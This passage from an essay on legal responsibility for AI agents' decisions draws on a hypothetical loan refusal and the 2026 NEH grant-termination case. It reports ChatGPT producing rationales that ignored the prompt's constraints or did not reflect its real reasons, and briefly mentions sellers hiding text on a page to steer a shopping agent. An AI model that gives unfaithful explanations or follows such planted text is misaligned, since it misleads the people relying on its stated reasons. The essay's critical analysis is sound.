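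A regulator could reduce this incentive by specifying what lenders must keep for each refusal, such as the prompt, the tool results and the trace, and for how long. A missing trace would then be a breach. Zhao and colleagues likewise want auditors to report a lost log as a separate failure, whatever they conclude about the agent's conduct. Commitments would make such a rule easier to enforce. If the lender had to file a digest of each trace with an outside party before sending a refusal, it could not claim that the trace for A-1047 had never existed, though it could still fail to produce it.

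## Who is responsible when a machine supplied the reason?

Even a complete and genuine record does not settle who is responsible for what it records. Suppose the trace for A-1047 shows that the agent counted the postcode against the applicant. The lender may argue that it never told the agent to do that, so the reason was the machine's. In 2026 a federal court in New York considered a similar defence in a case about grants to historians, writers and museums.

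### The humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, books, archives and exhibitions. In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour in May 2026 (*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in the case show in unusual detail how machine-written reasons got into an official decision.

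Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that looked for spending to cut, and neither had previous experience in government or in awarding grants. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the agency's grants by their connection to DEI, and Fox then looked for more to cut among those the staff had considered unrelated to it.

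Fox gave ChatGPT a grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists an exhibit in which he did this for 1,162 grants. In that version of the prompt, he also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". ChatGPT used both anyway in answers that McMahon quotes, and one was well over the character limit.

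Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. The projects ChatGPT labelled as DEI included a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the preservation of old Boston Pops recordings and talks about Chinese American veterans. It didn't label a reading programme for veterans in West Texas as DEI, and the reason it gave was that the programme "focuses on veterans".

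Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". The spreadsheets went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's signature on them.

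The letters mentioned the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but not the rationale for the individual grant. A historian who received one could not have learned from it that a chatbot had assessed her project. The court could not have learned this from the government's first set of documents either, because none of the 27 items mentioned ChatGPT. The government produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

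Some messages were permanently lost because officials had used Signal and let it delete them automatically. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, and they had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. Plaintiffs with less evidence might have lost the case and still been unable to prove that intent.

### Blaming ChatGPT

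According to McMahon, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. In the passage she quotes from its brief, however, the government claimed only that Fox used ChatGPT to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale". She rejected the argument either way, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI made up, and who can't escape punishment by blaming the software.

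Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could identify one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT, and McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. She held that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a man about discounts for bereaved travellers. When he brought a claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

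McMahon's decision has three separate grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government ended grants because of viewpoints it saw in them, or because it associated them with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** It used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as criteria.
- **Lack of authority.** Congress had given the power over these grants to the head of the NEH, and none to DOGE.

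The case would probably have ended the same way without AI. DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read every application and written each rationale himself. He had also searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal" and "Gay", which was separate evidence of discrimination. McMahon didn't decide the Administrative Procedure Act claim, a claim that would have tested whether the government's reasons were good enough. The case therefore doesn't establish that machine-written reasons are unlawful, or how carefully an official must check them.

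McMahon's order cancels the termination notices but doesn't make the government pay. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, warns that grantees may have to sue for the money in another court. ACLS, the association the case is named after, has also pursued an appeal about the closing of NEH offices and programmes, with argument set for 29 May 2026. That appeal concerns claims McMahon dismissed in 2025, not her ruling on the grants.

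### Did ChatGPT's reasons have to be faithful?

Fox's prompt asked for a yes or no first and an explanation second, so unless ChatGPT did hidden reasoning beforehand, it generated each explanation to fit an answer it had already given. McMahon thought it might have supplied rationales just to satisfy Fox. Yet on equal protection, she accepted hundreds of them as showing that ChatGPT had flagged a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. That inference is weak because models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their answers.

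It did little harm here because Fox had adopted ChatGPT's rationales as his own, so nobody needed to know how ChatGPT had produced them. One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. When a lawyer asked Fox why that counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

The head of the Authors Guild said that DOGE had used a chatbot to invent "pretextual reasons". That is true of the explanations for the plastics history and the Dutch house, neither of which had anything to do with DEI. But the government openly admitted that it ended grants because it perceived them as related to DEI, so it wasn't hiding its real reason. McMahon pointed out that a grant labeled as DEI was marked for termination whether or not the label was correct.

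### When the law asks why

The three grounds in the NEH case depend on reasons to different degrees. The free-speech ground depends on them directly, because the government may end a grant for many reasons but not because it dislikes the grantee's opinions. For equal protection, McMahon had to know which criteria DOGE used, but because DOGE had used race explicitly, its motive for doing so didn't affect how strictly she had to review the decision. The lack-of-authority ground depended on who made the decision, and DOGE's reasons could not have given it the authority it lacked.

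Other areas of law vary in the same way.

| Legal question | Does the reason matter? | What a court would ask about A-1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | Yes | Did the lender refuse her because of her ethnicity, using her postcode as a stand-in? |
| Bad faith or retaliation | Yes | Did it refuse her because she had complained before? |
| Using a power for a forbidden purpose | Yes | If a public agency ran the scheme, was it pursuing an aim the law rules out? |
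| Having no power to decide | No | Had anyone with authority allowed the agent to refuse loans? |
| Duty to state the principal reasons | Yes | Was the ratio really a principal reason? |
| Negligence | Usually not | Did the lender take reasonable care when it set up the agent? |
| Strict liability | No | Did a defective product cause a kind of harm that the law covers? |

Negligence law has long been able to judge people without considering their state of mind. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Others warned him that it could catch fire, but he said he would chance it, and the cottages burned down. The court judged him by what a prudent person would have done, and acting on his own best judgement was no defence. But reasons sometimes matter. A driver who swerves to avoid a child has a better defence than one who swerves while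 reading a text message.

Strict liability goes further because it applies even when nobody was careless. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so they wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan.

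The claims that don't depend on reasons are a poor fit for the applicant's loss. A discrimination claim fits best, but it may require her to show why an agent did something when nobody can read its reasons.

### Judging an AI by what it does

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules apply only to someone with a certain intention or state of mind. Today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company could escape those rules by handing the work to a program. Ayres and Balkin see AI programs as acting for the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. To prevent this escape, they want the law to hold the programs to objective standards, which in practice means holding those people and companies to them.

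The law could assign responsibility for a machine's actions without proving what the machine intended. It could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could apply a standard that doesn't depend on intention, such as reasonable care or strict liability. Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure can win a defamation case only by showing that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs. A chatbot has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would treat one that falsely accuses someone of a crime as a badly designed product, and ask what its makers did to reduce the risk of false accusations.

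For A-1047, the court would ask whether a lender that gives an agent notes about postcodes can foresee that the agent will use them, and the lender plainly can. The court would not have to find that the agent itself was prejudiced.

American discrimination law makes the presumption of intent hard to adopt, however. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs, which shut most women out of the best ones. The legislature knew this would happen, but the Supreme Court found no intentional discrimination, which would have required the state to act "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts presumed that an AI agent intended every foreseeable effect, a lender could be liable for its software's decisions where it would not be liable for the same decisions by its staff. Ayres and Balkin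 might accept that result, but it goes further than stopping companies from using AI to lower their duties.

An objective standard also needs something to compare the agent with. A typical loan officer is one candidate, but other ways of setting up the same agent, including one without access to the notes in the lender's files, may be a better comparison. An agent may read every note, which no officer has time to do, and so pick up influences that an officer would have missed.

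Some people will feel that judging an organization by its risk controls instead of its intent overlooks the actual wrong. A borrower who believes that a lender turned her down because of where people like her live wants more than a finding that its risk controls were below average. That is a fair complaint about what a verdict expresses, but a weaker reason to keep intent as the test, because she may get no verdict at all if she has to prove an intention that nobody had.

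### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had worried about who is responsible for a machine's behavior for two decades before AI agents appeared. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control and sufficiently foresee. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias argues that holding either one responsible would then be unjust, and that the machine can't be held responsible in their place. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

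One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the exact outcome. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, can be responsible for a bite without having known whom it would bite. The lender could not have predicted that its agent would act on one particular note that morning, but it could have predicted that an agent with access to such notes would sometimes act on them.

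In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that people create or avoid a responsibility gap through the arrangements they make. A company can agree in advance to answer for whatever its system does, and a law can require it to.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility: blame for harm, the ability to explain one's conduct to others, the duty of public bodies to account for themselves, and the duty to prevent harm. A rule that makes the lender pay closes none of these gaps completely. The applicant might get compensation even though no one at the company did anything blameworthy and no one there can tell her why it refused her.

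### Four candidates in the loan case

The lender is the easiest to hold responsible. It wrote the policy, chose the agent, gave it access to the notes and sent the refusal in its own name. McMahon's ruling concerns the US government's duties under the Constitution and doesn't bind a private lender, but her reasoning carries over well. The lender also owes the applicant a lawful decision and an accurate statement of reasons, whoever supplied the software.

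The provider controls things that the lender can't see, such as how it trained the agent and what it tested. If the provider promised that the agent would ignore area statistics, the lender may have a claim under their contract. The applicant has no contract with the provider, but that may not always protect the provider from a claim. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to proceed with a discrimination claim against a company that supplied screening software, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to the company. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

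No employee reviewed A-1047. Suppose the lender responds to the complaint by having a clerk approve every refusal. She gets 200 a day, sees only the agent's sentence about the ratio, and can't open the notes. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the clerk takes the blame for a system she barely controls. McDonald was in a similar position at the NEH. His name was on every letter, but McMahon called it a "fig leaf" and looked at who had actually decided.

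An action log is good evidence of who is responsible because it can show which documents the clerk opened, how long she spent on each case and how often she overruled the agent. If she read the postcode note and could have stopped the refusal, she shares responsibility for it. If she had half a minute for the case and no access to the file, the manager who designed her job and whoever approved the agent's access to the notes are better candidates.

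Suppose the note's author was an analyst who wrote it to help the collections team plan its work, two years before the lender bought the agent. The note was true and had a legitimate use, so it would be harsh to blame the analyst for a later use. Blame would be fairer if the analyst had known that an agent would read the note when deciding on loans, or had carelessly used old figures. Even then, someone would have to rerun the application to find out whether the note had affected the decision.

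So someone is responsible for A-1047 under most of the rules in the table, but a rule that requires intent could leave no one responsible. The analyst described arrears, the manager wanted the agent to be well informed, the provider sold a general tool, and the clerk approved what she saw. None of them meant to treat anyone worse because of where they live, but the decision may have been based on the postcode.

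### Recording what the agent was told

It would be easier to divide responsibility if the parties could prove what instructions the agent had. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, does this for shopping. It uses *mandates*, signed records of what a user has authorised. If a user wants an agent to buy concert tickets while they are away from the screen, there are three:

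1. The user signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.
2. When the tickets go on sale, the agent chooses some that meet the conditions, and a *cart mandate* fixes the exact items and price.
3. A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A user who is present signs the cart mandate after seeing what is in it.

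If the user's limit is $200 and the agent pays $250, comparing the mandates shows that the agent went beyond its instructions. But suppose it pays $180 for a seat behind a pillar when a seat with a clear view cost $190. Both were within the limit, so the user authorised the purchase in general and the agent chose the seat. The mandates don't show why it chose that one. It may have done so because it was cheaper, or because the seller hid text on the page to steer it.

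The protocol handles payments, but a lender could sign its instructions to a loan agent in the same way. The signed record would have to contain the policy, the full prompt and the list of tools, with the name of the manager who approved them. It would affect A-1047 as follows:

- If the instructions told the agent to consider local arrears, the lender chose to use them, and can't say that the reason was the machine's.
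- If they said nothing about local arrears, the lender left the matter to the agent.
- If they banned area statistics and the agent used them anyway, the lender has a stronger complaint against the provider. It still has to answer to the applicant.

The agent's list of tools matters as much as the wording of its policy. A lender could sign a faultless policy and then give the agent a tool that searches notes about postcodes.

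In the NEH case, Fox's short prompt was probably better evidence than the reasons the machine gave in response. Nobody had signed the prompt, but Fox had kept it in a spreadsheet and the government admitted that he used it. It showed what DOGE was looking for, while the machine's answers ranged from plausible to absurd.

### Reviewing the system instead of the decision

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that courts pay more attention to how well an agency has tested its AI. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Judges can't examine every decision these systems affect, but one evaluation of a system can cover many decisions.

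Under the proposal, an agency would keep a *Model and System Dossier* on each AI system it uses in a decision, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The agency would have to follow a fresh legal procedure if an update changed the system enough to amount to a change in the rule. Under *deference to audit*, courts would check that the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than defer to its expertise as they once did.

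Agencies would still have to give reasons. The dossier would add to the record that courts already review, and the article also proposes that judges use AI to examine an agency's reasoning more closely. But review would depend somewhat less on the explanation of a decision and more on evidence about the system that produced it. This is sensible, since an agent can generate a good explanation for almost any refusal.

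But people usually complain about a single decision. Suppose the loan agency audits 1,000 refusals by rerunning them with neutral postcode notes, and 20 become approvals. If the standard allows up to 3%, the agent passes at 2%. The applicant in A-1047 may be one of the 20. She can't tell from the audit unless her own application was in the sample, and a court that deferred to the audit would reject her complaint.

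An audit is even less useful against a simple mistake. The agent might add up debts correctly in 99% of cases, but an applicant with a receipt for a debt she has repaid knows that her case is in the other 1%. She needs a stated reason that includes the 43% figure, so that she can see the total is wrong.

Audits are much better suited to complaints about a method. In the NEH case, the government argued that the court would have to check individually whether each grant had been properly labelled. McMahon disagreed, because DOGE had put all the grants through the same process, and whether that process was lawful was a single question for more than 1,400 grantees. If an audit found that neutral notes reversed 600 of 1,000 refusals, every refused borrower would have a serious complaint, even if her own case had not been rerun.

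The result also depends on what the auditors measure. An accuracy test would have caught the errors about the plastics history and the Dutch house. But even if ChatGPT had correctly identified every DEI-related grant, ending those grants because of their viewpoint would have been just as unconstitutional, and DOGE would still have had no authority to do it. The most useful entry in a dossier on Fox's system would therefore have been the system's purpose.

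If courts defer to an agency because of its audits, the agency also has an incentive to choose tests it expects to pass. Courts could limit this by deferring only on the questions an audit answered. A good audit might then settle whether the loan agent is reliable in general. An applicant who can point to something specific, such as a repaid debt or a note about her postcode, would still be entitled to have her application examined and rerun.
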